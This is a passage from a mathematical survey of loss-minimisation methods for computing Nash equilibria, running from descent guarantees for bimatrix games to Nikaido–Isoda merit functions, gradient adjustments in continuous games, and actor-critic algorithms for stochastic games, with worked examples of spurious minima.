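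The project began with an email from Davit Gondauri about a preprint that reports a guarantee of $1/3-7.5\times10^{-45}$. This is only formally below 1/3, and Li and Li wanted a construction that was clearly better. They then also tried to get below 0.3 with Codex, but the proofs became too complex and they obtained no certified bound.

### What the descent contributes

All the methods above share one descent, so the differences between their guarantees come from the construction that follows it:

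| What follows the descent | Guarantee | Does a known game attain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | yes |
| Mixtures of stationary and dual strategies (Tsaknakis and Spirakis) | 0.3393 | yes |
| Also a best response to an equal mixture (Deligkas and colleagues) | 1/3 | yes |
| SimpleMixing in two rounds, and OptimalMixing (Li and Li) | 0.30954 | not known |

The descent contributes the duality inequality to the worst-case proofs. A best response yields comparisons of one player's payoffs against one fixed opponent strategy. The duality inequality involves both players' payoffs and holds for every pair $(x',y')$, so with five row strategies and five column strategies it supplies 25 comparisons. Li and Li say this is why adding more strategies after the descent keeps helping. A low regret at the stationary point is useful in practice, but the worst-case proofs have to assume that it is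 high.

For symmetric games, a method without descent now has a better guarantee than 0.30954. If both players use the same strategy $x$ and the row player's payoff matrix is $A$, their common regret is $\max_i(Ax)_i-x^\top Ax$. Jaillet and Farina replace the quadratic term $x^\top Ax$ with the lowest payoff that $x$ gets against any single action. This gives an upper bound on the regret that is convex and piecewise linear, so a linear program can minimise it exactly.

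If the minimum value $v$ is small enough, the method returns the minimiser. Otherwise, the dual solution contains a strategy that gets at least $v$ against every action and at least $2v$ against itself, so its regret is at most $1-2v$. Together, these cases guarantee a regret of at most 1/3. To lower this bound, the method repeatedly mixes in a small amount of a strategy that limits the payoffs of the current near-best responses. Thirteen such steps are enough for 0.3, and with more steps the guarantee approaches $1-1/\sqrt2\approx0.2929$.

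In the example game, this method returns the wrong corner. If both players use action 2 with probability $t$, the convex function is $0.2+0.4t$, which is smallest at $t=0$. Its value there, 0.2, is below the target, so the method stops. The function has no spurious local minima, but its global minimum is not an equilibrium. So although this method has the better guarantee, 0.2929, it does worse in this game than the Tsaknakis–Spirakis method does from most starting points.

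### How far the guarantees can go

An algorithm exists for any fixed ε if it can take more than polynomial time. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta proved in 2003 that every bimatrix game with $n$ actions per player has an ε-equilibrium in which the number of actions each player uses grows like $\log n/\varepsilon^2$. Trying all such profiles takes time $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$, which is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only logarithmically in $n$. For 1,000 actions, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$.

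In 2016 Aviad Rubinstein showed that for small enough ε this is close to the best possible. He assumed that the hardest problems in PPAD, the complexity class that contains the search for Nash equilibria, take exponential time (the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD). If so, there is a constant $\varepsilon^*>0$ such that finding an ε-equilibrium for any $\varepsilon<\varepsilon^*$ takes time at least $n^{(\log n)^{1-o(1)}}$, where $o(1)$ goes to zero as $n$ grows.

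This limits every algorithm, not only descent methods. If the hypothesis is true, better constructions cannot bring the polynomial-time guarantee down to zero. But Deligkas and colleagues describe $\varepsilon^*$ as very small and unspecified, so Rubinstein's theorem does not rule out a polynomial-time method that guarantees 0.1 or even 0.01.

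## Games with continuous actions: the Nikaido–Isoda function and squared gradients

The methods so far assume that each player has a finite list of actions. In many games, a player instead chooses a number or a vector from a continuous range, such as a firm's output or the weights of a neural network. Regret and the losses built from it still make sense in these games, but finding a best response now means solving a separate optimisation problem. Several formulations replace that problem with something easier to compute or smoother.

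### The function and its regularised form

In 1955 Nikaido and Isoda introduced a function of two profiles:

$$\Psi(x,y)=\sum_i\bigl[u_i(y_i,x_{-i})-u_i(x)\bigr].$$

Each term is player $i$'s gain from switching from $x_i$ to $y_i$ while the others stay at $x$. Maximising over $y$ gives the merit function $V(x)=\max_y\Psi(x,y)$, which measures how far $x$ is from being an equilibrium. Each $y_i$ appears in only one term, so $V$ is the sum of the players' regrets.

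A standard extension of Nash's existence theorem guarantees that a game with continuous actions has an equilibrium if each player's set of actions is closed, bounded and convex, and each player's payoff is continuous, and concave in that player's own action. Without concavity there may be no equilibrium, and then the minimum of $V$ is not 0.

Even with concave payoffs, $V$ can have kinks where several best responses tie, and it can be infinite if the actions are unbounded. Von Heusinger and Kanzow (2006), in *Optimization Reformulations of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem Using Nikaido-Isoda-Type Functions*, fix both problems with a quadratic penalty on the distance between $x$ and $y$:

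$$V_\alpha(x)=\max_y\Bigl[\Psi(x,y)-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert x-y\rVert^2\Bigr],\qquad \alpha>0.$$

With concave payoffs, the maximiser $y_\alpha(x)$ is now unique, and $V_\alpha$ is differentiable if the payoffs are. Their paper also covers games in which the players share a constraint, such as a cap on total pollution.

The penalty does not change the zeros. Suppose a player can gain $g>0$ by moving a distance $d$. By concavity, moving a fraction $\theta$ of the way gains at least $\theta g$, while the penalty is $\alpha\theta^2d^2/2$. For small enough $\theta$ the gain exceeds the penalty, so $V_\alpha$ is positive.

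The penalty can make a spurious local minimum harder to avoid, though. In the example game, where $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities of the dominant action 2, the wrong corner $a=b=0$ is a strict local minimum of $V_\alpha$ for every $\alpha$. On the diagonal $a=b=t$, descent ends there from any start below

$$t=\frac{0.4+\alpha}{1.2+\alpha}.$$

This threshold is 1/3 without the penalty and about 0.64 for $\alpha=1$. A run that starts with both players mixing equally therefore ends at the wrong corner with the penalty, whereas descent on the sum of regrets reaches the equilibrium from the same start.

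### When a stationary point is an equilibrium

Most of the literature on continuous games uses costs $f_i=-u_i$, which the players minimise, and we do the same from here on. Let $y=y_\alpha(x)$. Von Heusinger and Kanzow prove that a stationary point $x$ of $V_\alpha$ is an equilibrium if the following holds there whenever $x\ne y$:

$$\sum_i\bigl[\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_i(y_i,x_{-i})\bigr]^\top(x-y)>0.$$

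Here $\nabla f_i$ contains the derivatives with respect to all players' actions. The proof shows that moving from $x$ towards $y$ lowers $V_\alpha$ at a rate of at least the left-hand side, so $x$ is not stationary if the left-hand side is positive.

Suppose two players have costs $\frac12x^2-cxy$ and $\frac12y^2-cxy$. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the components of the difference between the profile and its maximiser. The left-hand side of the condition is then $d_1^2+d_2^2-2cd_1d_2$, which is positive for all nonzero differences exactly when $|c|<1$, that is, when each player's marginal cost depends more on their own action than on the opponent's. A duopoly with linear demand also satisfies the condition, because a firm's own output lowers its marginal revenue twice as fast as its rival's output does.

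Finite games cannot satisfy the condition everywhere. For a bimatrix game with payoff matrices $R$ and $C$, the left-hand side is $-d_1^\top(R+C)\,d_2$, which changes sign when $d_1$ does. In a zero-sum game it is always 0, so the strict inequality fails. In the example game it is negative at the wrong corner.

*On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty* (Marrinan, Shanbhag and Yousefian, 2025) extends the approach to costs that are averages over random events and can only be estimated by sampling. The method estimates the maximiser $y_\alpha(x)$ from samples, uses it to estimate the gradient of $V_\alpha$, takes a step, and projects back onto the permitted actions. With a fixed step size, it needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps and $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples to bring the expected distance from stationarity below $\varepsilon$. With shrinking step sizes,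 it needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps and $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples.

Marrinan and colleagues stress that this needs neither monotonicity (the players' combined gradients pointing consistently away from a solution) nor a potential function (a single function that tracks every player's gains). Their claim holds for reaching a stationary point, but to conclude that the point is an equilibrium, they rely on the inequality above, which von Heusinger and Kanzow describe as a kind of strict monotonicity.

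### The difference of two regularised functions

The function $V_\alpha$ still has to be minimised under constraints. Von Heusinger and Kanzow remove them by taking two parameters $\alpha<\beta$ and minimising $V_{\alpha\beta}=V_\alpha-V_\beta$ over all real vectors. This difference is never negative, and it is zero only at equilibria because

$$V_{\alpha\beta}(x)\ \ge\ \tfrac{\beta-\alpha}{2}\,\lVert x-y_\beta(x)\rVert^2,$$

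and a profile that coincides with its own maximiser is an equilibrium.

With the values they used, $\alpha=0.02$ and $\beta=0.05$, this function solves the example game from every starting point in the square. The penalties are so weak that both maximisers are the true best response, action 2, and the difference reduces to

$$V_{\alpha\beta}=0.015\,\bigl[(1-a)^2+(1-b)^2\bigr].$$

This measures the squared distance to the best response, not how much a player would gain by moving there, so the two regrets no longer conflict.

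The same function fails in matching pennies, where the sum of regrets is convex. Suppose the loser pays the winner 1, the player who wants a match plays heads with probability $a$, and the player who wants a mismatch plays heads with probability $b$. Near $a=0.8$, $b=0.5$, the function equals $240(b-\frac12)^2+0.015\,b^2$. This does not depend on $a$, so the function has a line of spurious local minima with $b$ just below 1/2. At the minimum with $a=0.8$, the second player could gain about 0.6 by always playing tails. Much larger values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ remove these minima but bring back the trap in the example game.

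Von Heusinger and Kanzow tested the function on five small problems from economics and engineering, including a duopoly, an electricity market and a model of firms polluting a river. Their gradient method took between 3 and 18 iterations, against 20 to 50 for an older method that repeatedly moves part of the way towards the best responses. Each iteration of their method solves two optimisation problems instead of one, so the saving in computation is smaller than the iteration counts suggest. All the runs reached an equilibrium, but each problem was run from only one starting point, so the results give little evidence about stationary points that are not equilibria.

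### One gradient step instead of a best response

If a player's cost is not convex in their own action, finding the best response can be as hard as the original problem. In the game with costs $f_1=x_1x_2$ and $f_2=-x_1x_2$ and no bounds on the actions, a best response usually does not exist. Raghunathan, Cherian and Jha (2019), in *Game Theoretic Optimization via Gradient-based Nikaido-Isoda Function*, avoid both problems by replacing the best response with a single gradient step:

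$$V(x;\eta)=\sum_i\bigl[f_i(x)-f_i(x_i-\eta\nabla_if_i(x),\,x_{-i})\bigr],$$

where $\nabla_if_i$ is the derivative of player $i$'s cost with respect to player $i$'s own action. They prove that, for small enough $\eta$, each term lies between $\frac{\eta}{2}$ and $\frac{3\eta}{2}$ times $\lVert\nabla_if_i(x)\rVert^2$. The function is therefore zero exactly where every player's own gradient vanishes. If each cost is convex in the player's own action, these points are the equilibria.

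Gradient descent on this function converges to a stationary point, which may not be a zero. Raghunathan and colleagues prove convergence to a zero under the assumption that $V\le\frac{1}{2\mu}\lVert\nabla V\rVert^2$ for some $\mu>0$, which makes every stationary point a zero. When all costs are quadratic, the function is convex, even if the costs are not.

The gradient of $V(x;\eta)$ contains second derivatives of the costs, but only multiplied by a vector. Raghunathan and colleagues approximate this product by a difference of two gradients, which is exact for quadratic costs.

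They compared the method with five others, including plain gradient descent and the widely used optimiser Adam:

- In bilinear games like the one above, with ten variables, their method converged at a steady geometric rate, while gradient descent and optimistic mirror descent diverged.
- In quadratic games with non-convex costs, almost all the other methods diverged. The measure of success was the size of the players' gradients, which is essentially what their method minimises. A quadratic cost that curves downwards in the player's own action has no minimum, so a game with such a cost has no equilibrium, and divergence is not a mistake there.
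- In a one-dimensional version of a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces data and another tries to tell it from real data, the new method stopped after 77 iterations on average and Adam after 3,048. But its mean error was 2.11, against 0.64 for Adam.

The last game has only one point where both players' gradients are zero, although Raghunathan and colleagues say it has several local solutions. The gradients also approach zero far from that point, and a run that minimises their size can drift out to that region.

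### Squared gradients and curves that nearly touch

Since $V(x;\eta)$ is within a constant factor of the squared gradients, we can also minimise those directly. Stack the players' own gradients into the joint gradient $\xi=(\nabla_1f_1,\dots,\nabla_nf_n)$ and take

$$\Phi(x)=\tfrac12\lVert\xi(x)\rVert^2,\qquad \nabla\Phi=J^\top\xi,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of $\xi$. If $J$ is invertible, the gradient of $\Phi$ is zero only where $\xi=0$. If $J$ is singular, $J^\top\xi$ can be zero even though some player could still reduce their cost. Raghunathan and colleagues show that this cannot happen if $\xi$ is strongly monotone, which means that the symmetric part of $J$ stays above a fixed positive multiple of the identity.

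The function $\Phi$ suits only games whose equilibria lie away from the edges of the players' action sets, because a player's gradient need not be zero at an equilibrium on an edge. In the example game, $\Phi$ is 0.64 at the equilibrium and 0.04 at the wrong corner, its global minimum over the square. Gemp and colleagues adapt squared gradients to mixed strategies in a loss designed to be estimated by sampling.

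A joint project shows how a singular $J$ creates a bad minimum. Two people choose efforts $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1.5, with costs

$$f_1=\tfrac12x^2-x\,\varphi(y),\qquad f_2=\tfrac12y^2-y\,\varphi(x).$$

Each cost is convex in the player's own effort, and the best response to an opponent's effort $t$ is $\varphi(t)$. Take $\varphi(t)=0.4t+1.05t^2-0.5t^3$, which rises throughout this range, so each person works harder if the other does. Plotted in the plane, the two best-response curves $x=\varphi(y)$ and $y=\varphi(x)$ meet only at the equilibria. Because $\varphi$ is increasing, they can meet only on the diagonal $x=y=t$, where the gap is

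$$t-\varphi(t)=0.5\,t\,(t^2-2.1t+1.2).$$

The gap is zero only at $t=0$, so the only equilibrium is for both to do nothing. But the curves come close to each other again near $t=1$. On the diagonal $\Phi$ is the square of the gap:

| Effort of both | Best response | Gap | $\Phi$ | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | the equilibrium |
| 0.4 | 0.296 | 0.104 | 0.0108 | saddle |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | spurious local minimum |
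| 1.5 | 1.275 | 0.225 | 0.0506 | not stationary |

At $x=y=1$ the slope of $\varphi$ is 1, so

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \xi=\begin{pmatrix}0.05\\0.05\end{pmatrix},\qquad J^\top\xi=0.$$

Both players want to reduce their effort. But if one does, the other's best response falls by the same amount, so to first order the gap between their efforts and their best responses stays the same. In any game of this form, a positive local minimum of the gap gives a strict local minimum of $\Phi$ if the gap has positive curvature there. Gradient flow on $\Phi$ ends at the bad point whenever it starts on the diagonal above 0.4.

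Changing the formulation does not help in this game. With these costs,

$$V=\Phi,\qquad V_\alpha=\frac{\Phi}{1+\alpha},\qquad V(x;\eta)=\eta(2-\eta)\,\Phi,$$

and $V_{\alpha\beta}$ is also a multiple of $\Phi$. All of them have the same minima. Von Heusinger and Kanzow's condition fails at the bad point, but only just, because the left-hand side is exactly 0 there.

A player could gain only 0.00125 by deviating from the bad point, so a stopping test with a tolerance of one-thousandth of the payoff range would accept it as an approximate equilibrium. Each player's payoff is 0.45 there and 0 at the equilibrium. The gap can be larger if the best response rises more abruptly, because the curves can then be far apart even where they are closest.

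If each player follows their own gradient, both efforts pass the bad point and fall to 0 from every starting point. They slow down near the bad point, where their speed is 0.05, but do not stop.

### Zeros that are not equilibria

The joint project has convex costs, so every zero of its losses is an equilibrium. Without convexity, a run may reach 0 at a point that is not an equilibrium. *A Regularized Nikaido–Isoda Function Approach to Multi-Leader–Follower Games* (Hori, Okuno and Fukuda, 2026) gives an example with costs $f_1=-x_1^2x_2$ and $f_2=x_1x_2^2$ and actions between 0 and 1. At $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$, the first player could cut their cost from 0 to −1 by moving to $x_1=1$. But $V_\alpha$ with $\alpha=2$ is 0 there, because moving to $x_1=z$ gains the first player $z^2$ and the penalty is also $z^2$.

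The earlier argument for the penalty does not apply because the gain now grows with the square of the step. A smaller $\alpha$ removes this false zero, but for any $\alpha$, every point with $x_1=0$ and $0<x_2\le\alpha/2$ is a false zero, and the first player's regret there is $x_2$. The unregularised $V$ has no false zeros, but computing it requires each player's global best response.

Losses built from gradients have a more basic problem, because a gradient vanishes at a maximum as well as at a minimum. For a single player with cost $-\frac12x^2$, $\Phi=\frac12x^2$, and descent on $\Phi$ leads to $x=0$, where the cost is highest. *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach* (2022) acknowledges the same limitation in its merit function, which combines first-order conditions with a measure of constraint violation.

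A second-order check can reject some false zeros afterwards. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, call a point a differential Nash equilibrium if $\xi=0$ and each player's cost has positive curvature in every direction of that player's own action. This guarantees only a local equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only their own action slightly.

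Some games have no equilibrium for such a check to accept. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, constructs a two-player game whose costs are smooth and grow without limit far from the origin. Its joint gradient vanishes only at the origin, where both players' costs are at a strict local maximum. The joint gradient must also vanish at any equilibrium, so this game has none. $\Phi$ still has its only global minimum at the origin, and descent from nearby converges to it. The rule that a loss of 0 proves success, which Nash's theorem justifies in finite games, therefore does not carry over to games with continuous actions.

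### The n-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

Convexity is sufficient to exclude false zeros, but not necessary. In ordinary minimisation, a function satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality if its squared slope is at least a fixed multiple of its height above the minimum. The slope can then vanish only at a global minimum, even if the function is not convex. Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, require this of each player's cost in that player's own action:

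$$\lVert\nabla_if_i(x)\rVert^2\ \ge\ 2\mu_i\Bigl(f_i(x)-\min_{y_i}f_i(y_i,x_{-i})\Bigr)\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every } x.$$

The right-hand side is $2\mu_i$ times the player's regret. If every player's own gradient vanishes, every regret is zero, so the zeros of $\xi$ are exactly the equilibria. Chao and Etesami show that the condition holds for games in which players control a shared linear system at quadratic cost, if the players' control rules are bounded and the starting states vary in every direction. The cost in these games is not convex, even with one player.

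The condition does not rule out spurious minima of the losses. The joint project satisfies the inequality with equality for $\mu_i=1$, but still has its spurious minimum at $x=y=1$.

Chao and Etesami therefore need more assumptions to prove convergence at a known rate. Their basic algorithm picks a player at random, and that player takes a gradient step on their own cost. They measure progress by the sum of the players' costs minus the sum of their costs after best responses, which is the Nikaido–Isoda merit function $V$. If $V$ decreases fast enough when the players follow their own gradients, the algorithm converges to an equilibrium at a geometric rate. Rearranged, their requirement is that for some $\kappa<1$

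$$\sum_i\langle\nabla_iV,\nabla_if_i\rangle\ \ge\ (1-\kappa)\sum_i\lVert\nabla_if_i\rVert^2.$$

This rules out points like the wrong corner of the example game, because a profitable move there raises the sum of regrets.

For games where the requirement fails, they propose a method that switches between update directions depending on the current point. It follows the players' own gradients where doing so lowers $V$ fast enough. Elsewhere it mixes in the gradient of $V$, or uses the gradient of $V$ alone when the two are hard to combine. An inner loop of gradient steps estimates the best responses, and the number of steps required does not depend on how accurate the final answer must be.

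In their experiments, this method found an equilibrium that is a saddle for the players' gradients, while the basic algorithm moved away from it. The method also converged faster than the basic algorithm in a model of competing firms.

But every rule for choosing the direction is designed to lower $V$, and a method that only lowers $V$ cannot leave the region around a strict local minimum. In the joint project, with small steps, the adaptive method started near $x=y=1$ ends there, while the basic algorithm reaches the equilibrium. This does not contradict their theorems, because for steps that use only the gradient of $V$, they prove a convergence rate only if $V$ satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz-type inequality. The inequality fails at the bad point, where the gradient of $V$ is 0 but $V$ is not.

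Both algorithms are for games that satisfy the n-sided condition. Chao and Etesami propose no method for games that violate it, where a zero of $\xi$ may not be an equilibrium.

### Adjusting the joint gradient

An alternative is to follow the joint gradient $\xi$, with a correction, instead of minimising a loss. Without the correction, the update $x\leftarrow x-\eta\xi$ is stationary only where $\xi=0$, but it can cycle. Vater, Foglia and colleagues (2025), in *A low-rank symplectic gradient adjustment method for computing Nash equilibria*, give the example of costs $\frac12x^2+xy$ and $\frac12y^2-xy$. With $\eta=1$ and a start at $(1,1)$, the players visit the four points $(\pm1,\pm1)$ in turn and never reach the equilibrium at 0.

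The correction in symplectic gradient adjustment uses part of the gradient of $\Phi$. Any Jacobian splits into a symmetric part $S$ and an antisymmetric part $A$, and $J^\top\xi=S\xi-A\xi$. The antisymmetric part causes the rotation. The method keeps only the second term, scales it by $\tau>0$ and adds it to the joint gradient:

$$x\leftarrow x-\eta\,(I-\tau A)\,\xi.$$

The matrix $I-\tau A$ is invertible for every antisymmetric $A$, so the method can stop only where $\xi=0$. In the joint project, $A=0$ on the diagonal, so the method moves past the bad point as the uncorrected gradient does.

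However, the method can move away from equilibria. Vater and colleagues show this with costs $x^2+3xy$ and $y^2+3xy$, whose only equilibrium is at 0. Here $J$ is symmetric, so the correction is zero. Its eigenvalues are −1 and 5, and a run that starts at $(\varepsilon,-\varepsilon)$ moves further away at every step, for any step size. In this game $\Phi$ is convex, and descent on it reaches the equilibrium from every start. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that gradient-based learning in general-sum games almost surely avoids a class of such equilibria and can converge to points that are not equilibria.

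Vater and colleagues therefore assume that $J$ is invertible and positive semidefinite at the equilibrium. Their contribution is to approximate $A$ from successive gradients instead of computing second derivatives. On a small neural-network task, this approximation reached a similar loss to the exact method in less computing time.

Consensus optimisation combines the two approaches by following $\xi+\gamma J^\top\xi$. In the joint project it passes the bad point if $\gamma$ is below about 7.4. For larger $\gamma$ it gets stuck on the diagonal between 0.7 and 1, because $I+\gamma J^\top$, unlike $I-\tau A$, can be singular.

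None of these corrections guarantees convergence in general. Letcher constructs a zero-sum game in which many gradient-based methods, including symplectic gradient adjustment and consensus optimisation, almost surely keep moving within a bounded region forever if their step sizes are small. Descent on $\Phi$ cannot cycle like this, because each sufficiently small step lowers $\Phi$, but in Letcher's other game it can converge to the strict maximum.

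## Stochastic games: optimising policies and values together

In the games so far, each player chooses once. In a stochastic game, also called a Markov game, the players' choices affect both their immediate payoffs and the situation they face next. Two fleets that fish the same stock play such a game, because this year's catches affect next year's stock. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953.

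A player's regret in a stochastic game depends on everything that follows a deviation, so computing it exactly requires solving a long-run planning problem for that player. The usual formulation avoids this by optimising over the players' long-run values as well as their strategies.

### States, policies and values

A stochastic game has finitely many states, and every player sees the current one. In state $s$ all players choose actions at the same time. If the combination of actions is $a$, player $i$ receives $u_i(s,a)$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$. A payoff received $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one received now, where the discount factor $\gamma$ satisfies $0 \le \gamma < 1$.

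A stationary policy gives a player one mixed strategy for each state, which the player uses whenever the game is in that state. A profile $x$ now consists of one stationary policy for each player. The value $V_i^x(s)$ is player $i$'s expected discounted total payoff when play starts in $s$ and everyone follows $x$. It equals the expected immediate payoff plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. For fixed $x$, this gives one linear equation per state, and the system has exactly one solution because $\gamma<1$.

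A profile is an equilibrium if no player can raise their value in any state by changing policy. Fink and Takahashi independently proved in 1964 that every finite discounted stochastic game has an equilibrium in stationary policies.

### The nonlinear program

Let $v_i(s)$ be a variable that stands for player $i$'s value in state $s$. The one-step return of action $j$ is what player $i$ expects from playing $j$ now and then receiving $v_i$ of the next state:

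$$Q_i(s,j)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[u_i(s,j,a_{-i})+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,j,a_{-i})\,v_i(s')\Bigr],$$

where the other players draw their actions $a_{-i}$ from $x_{-i}(s)$. Filar, Schultz and colleagues (1991), in *Nonlinear programming and stationary equilibria in stochastic games*, extend Mangasarian and Stone's program to these games, with any number of players:

$$\min_{v,x}\;f(v,x)=\sum_i\sum_s\Bigl[v_i(s)-\sum_jx_i(s,j)\,Q_i(s,j)\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q_i(s,j)\le v_i(s)\ \text{for all } i,s,j.$$

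Each bracket is a player's value variable minus the one-step return of that player's policy. The return is an average of numbers that the constraints keep at or below $v_i(s)$, so no bracket is negative.

A feasible point with $f=0$ is an equilibrium. If the sum is 0, every gap is 0, so $v_i$ satisfies the equations that define $V_i^x$ and must equal it. Suppose player $i$ switches to any other policy. By the constraints, $v_i(s)$ is at least the payoff from one step of the new policy plus $\gamma$ times the expected $v_i$ of the next state. Applying the same inequality to each later state in turn shows that $v_i(s)$ is at least the full value of the new policy, so player $i$ cannot gain by switching.

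Conversely, if $x$ is an equilibrium and $v_i=V_i^x$, then all gaps are 0. The constraints also hold, because a player with an action whose one-step return exceeded $v_i(s)$ could gain by using that action whenever the game is in $s$.

The objective also limits the regret. If $f=\eta$ at a feasible point, no gap exceeds $\eta$, so $v_i$ exceeds the true value $V_i^x$ by at most $\eta+\gamma\eta+\gamma^2\eta+\dots=\eta/(1-\gamma)$. Since $v_i$ is at least the value of any deviation, no player's regret exceeds $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. The bound weakens as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Filar and colleagues give a similar program for players who care only about their long-run average payoff. In that setting, a small positive objective does not guarantee a near-equilibrium, and a stationary equilibrium may not exist.

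*A Study of Gradient Descent Schemes for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Prasad and Bhatnagar, 2015) shows that the constraints are essential. Without them, any profile reaches $f=0$ if $v_i$ is set to $V_i^x$.

With one state, the program reduces to the quadratic program for bimatrix games. The constraints become $(1-\gamma)v_i\ge\max_ju_i(j,x_{-i})$, and setting each $v_i$ to its smallest permitted value makes $f$ the sum of the players' one-round regrets. The program for the repeated example game therefore has the same spurious local minimum, where both players always use action 1 and $f=0.4$. For $\gamma=0.9$, the bound on each player's regret there is 4, but the actual regret is 2, because a player who switches gains 0.2 in every round.

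### Why zero-sum games are easier

*Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games* (Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar, 2014) cites a theorem from Filar and Vrieze's textbook, *Competitive Markov Decision Processes*, that every local minimum of the textbook's nonlinear program is global for two-player zero-sum stochastic games. This result is not obvious, because the constraints multiply one player's probabilities by the other's values, which makes the program non-convex even when the game is zero-sum.

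The reason is easiest to see if the objective is the sum of $v_1(s)+v_2(s)$ over all states, with the same constraints. Filar and colleagues use this objective for zero-sum games with average payoffs. Let $V^*$ be player 1's equilibrium value. The constraints force $v_1\ge V^*$ and $v_2\ge-V^*$, so the sum is 0 exactly at the equilibria.

Suppose $v_1$ is larger than $V^*$ in some state. Then there is a state $s$ where player 2 has a mixed strategy that keeps all of player 1's one-step returns strictly below $v_1(s)$. If player 2 moves slightly towards that strategy, every constraint on $v_1(s)$ becomes slack, so we can lower $v_1(s)$ a little. This only lowers the returns in other states, so all other constraints still hold. The objective falls, so the point was not a local minimum. The same argument applies to $v_2$.

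The argument works because, in a zero-sum game, a player who lowers the opponent's best payoff also raises their own guaranteed payoff. This need not hold in general-sum games. In the example game, each player can hold the other's best payoff down to 0.2 by using action 1, but at the equilibrium both best payoffs are 0.8. The sum of the values is therefore smallest when both players use action 1, which is not the equilibrium. To make the equilibria global minima, the objective has to subtract the payoffs the players actually get, which brings back the product of their probabilities.

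The choice of objective matters even for a single player. Suppose that in states 1 and 2 the player can stop, which gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the game, or continue to state 3, where the game ends with no reward. Let $\gamma=0.9$. The best policy is to stop. Now take the point where the player always continues, with $v(1)=v(2)=0.9$ and $v(3)=1$. Both actions in states 1 and 2 then have a one-step return of 0.9, so the gaps there are 0. The gap in state 3 is 1, so $f=1$.

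Lowering $v(3)$ by $\delta$ shrinks the gap there by $\delta$, but it also lowers the return from continuing by $0.9\delta$ in each of states 1 and 2. The values $v(1)$ and $v(2)$ cannot fall to match, because stopping still yields 0.9, and $f$ rises by $0.8\delta$. No other small change lowers $f$, so this is a spurious local minimum. It is not strict, because shifting probability towards stopping leaves $f$ at 1. Lowering $v(3)$ reduces $f$ only when the probabilities of continuing in states 1 and 2 add up to less than 10/9.

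If we add a second player who has no choices and receives the opposite payoffs, the game becomes zero-sum and the bad point remains. The sum of gaps therefore lacks the property in Filar and Vrieze's theorem. The bad point comes from the formulation, since linear programming solves one-player problems like this one. More generally, Raghavan notes in a survey of algorithms that if one player alone controls the transitions, a zero-sum game reduces to a linear program and a general-sum game to a linear complementarity problem.

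### Descent with a barrier

Prasad and Bhatnagar first tried gradient descent on the two-player program directly. The objective can be written as

$$f=\sum_i\sum_s\sum_jx_i(s,j)\,\bigl[v_i(s)-Q_i(s,j)\bigr],$$

a sum of products of two non-negative numbers. They found that the steepest descent direction usually pointed into the constraint boundary, so a run stopped as soon as it hit one. Alternating between the values and the policies, which makes every step a linear program, failed too.

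They therefore adapted an interior-point method by José Herskovits, which bends the descent direction away from nearby constraints so that the iterates never touch them. In their test, two agents collected two objects on a 4 × 4 grid and were penalised for landing on the same cell. Even for this small game, the optimisation problem has 9,632 variables and 16,676 constraints. Starting from uniform policies, the method reduced the objective from about 102 to nearly 0 in 278 iterations.

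That result comes from one run on one game, and the method guarantees only a stationary point. Prasad and Bhatnagar prove that a stationary point is an equilibrium if and only if at least one factor in every product above is 0, which is the same as saying $f=0$. They also give a rank condition that can be checked at a given point, and prove that gradient methods find an equilibrium if every stationary point satisfies it. But the condition requires the gradients of all the constraints to be linearly independent. After one redundant probability per player and state is removed, the program has twice as many constraints as variables, so no point can satisfy the condition.

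### An actor and a critic

Prasad and colleagues, in the 2014 paper, replace steepest descent with a direction designed to avoid local minima. Let $g_i(s,j)=Q_i(s,j)-v_i(s)$ be the advantage of action $j$, meaning how much better it is than the player's current value. A feasible point is an equilibrium exactly when $x_i(s,j)\,g_i(s,j)=0$ for every player, state and action. Their algorithm updates two things at once:

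- The critic moves each value towards the one-step return of the current policy: $v_i(s)\leftarrow v_i(s)+c_n\sum_jx_i(s,j)\,g_i(s,j)$.
- The actor changes each probability by $-b_n\sqrt{x_i(s,j)}\,\lvert g_i(s,j)\rvert\,\mathrm{sgn}\bigl(\partial f/\partial x_i(s,j)\bigr)$ and projects the result back onto valid probabilities. A smoothed sign function passes continuously through 0.

The step sizes $b_n$ and $c_n$ shrink over time, and $b_n/c_n$ goes to 0, so the policies change ever more slowly relative to the values. The critic therefore estimates the values of an almost fixed profile, and the actor updates the policies using values that are almost up to date. The proof also assumes that, under every profile, play keeps returning to every state.

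The model-based version, OFF-SGSP, computes all expectations from known payoffs and transition probabilities. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of players. The model-free version, ON-SGSP, learns during play. After each step, each player observes everyone's actions and payoffs and updates the values of all players using the difference $u_i+\gamma v_i(s')-v_i(s)$. A running average of these differences, summed over the players, estimates the slope of $f$. A player with $A$ actions needs about $2A+1$ multiplications per step.

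In their convergence proof, Prasad and colleagues divide the points where the actor stops into two groups. If no action has a positive advantage, the point is an equilibrium. Otherwise some unused action has a positive advantage, and they argue that the point is unstable because that action's probability would grow as soon as it became positive. They conclude that both versions converge to equilibria.

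That step of the proof fails. It assumes that the player's own advantage decides the sign of the slope, but their own formula for the slope is

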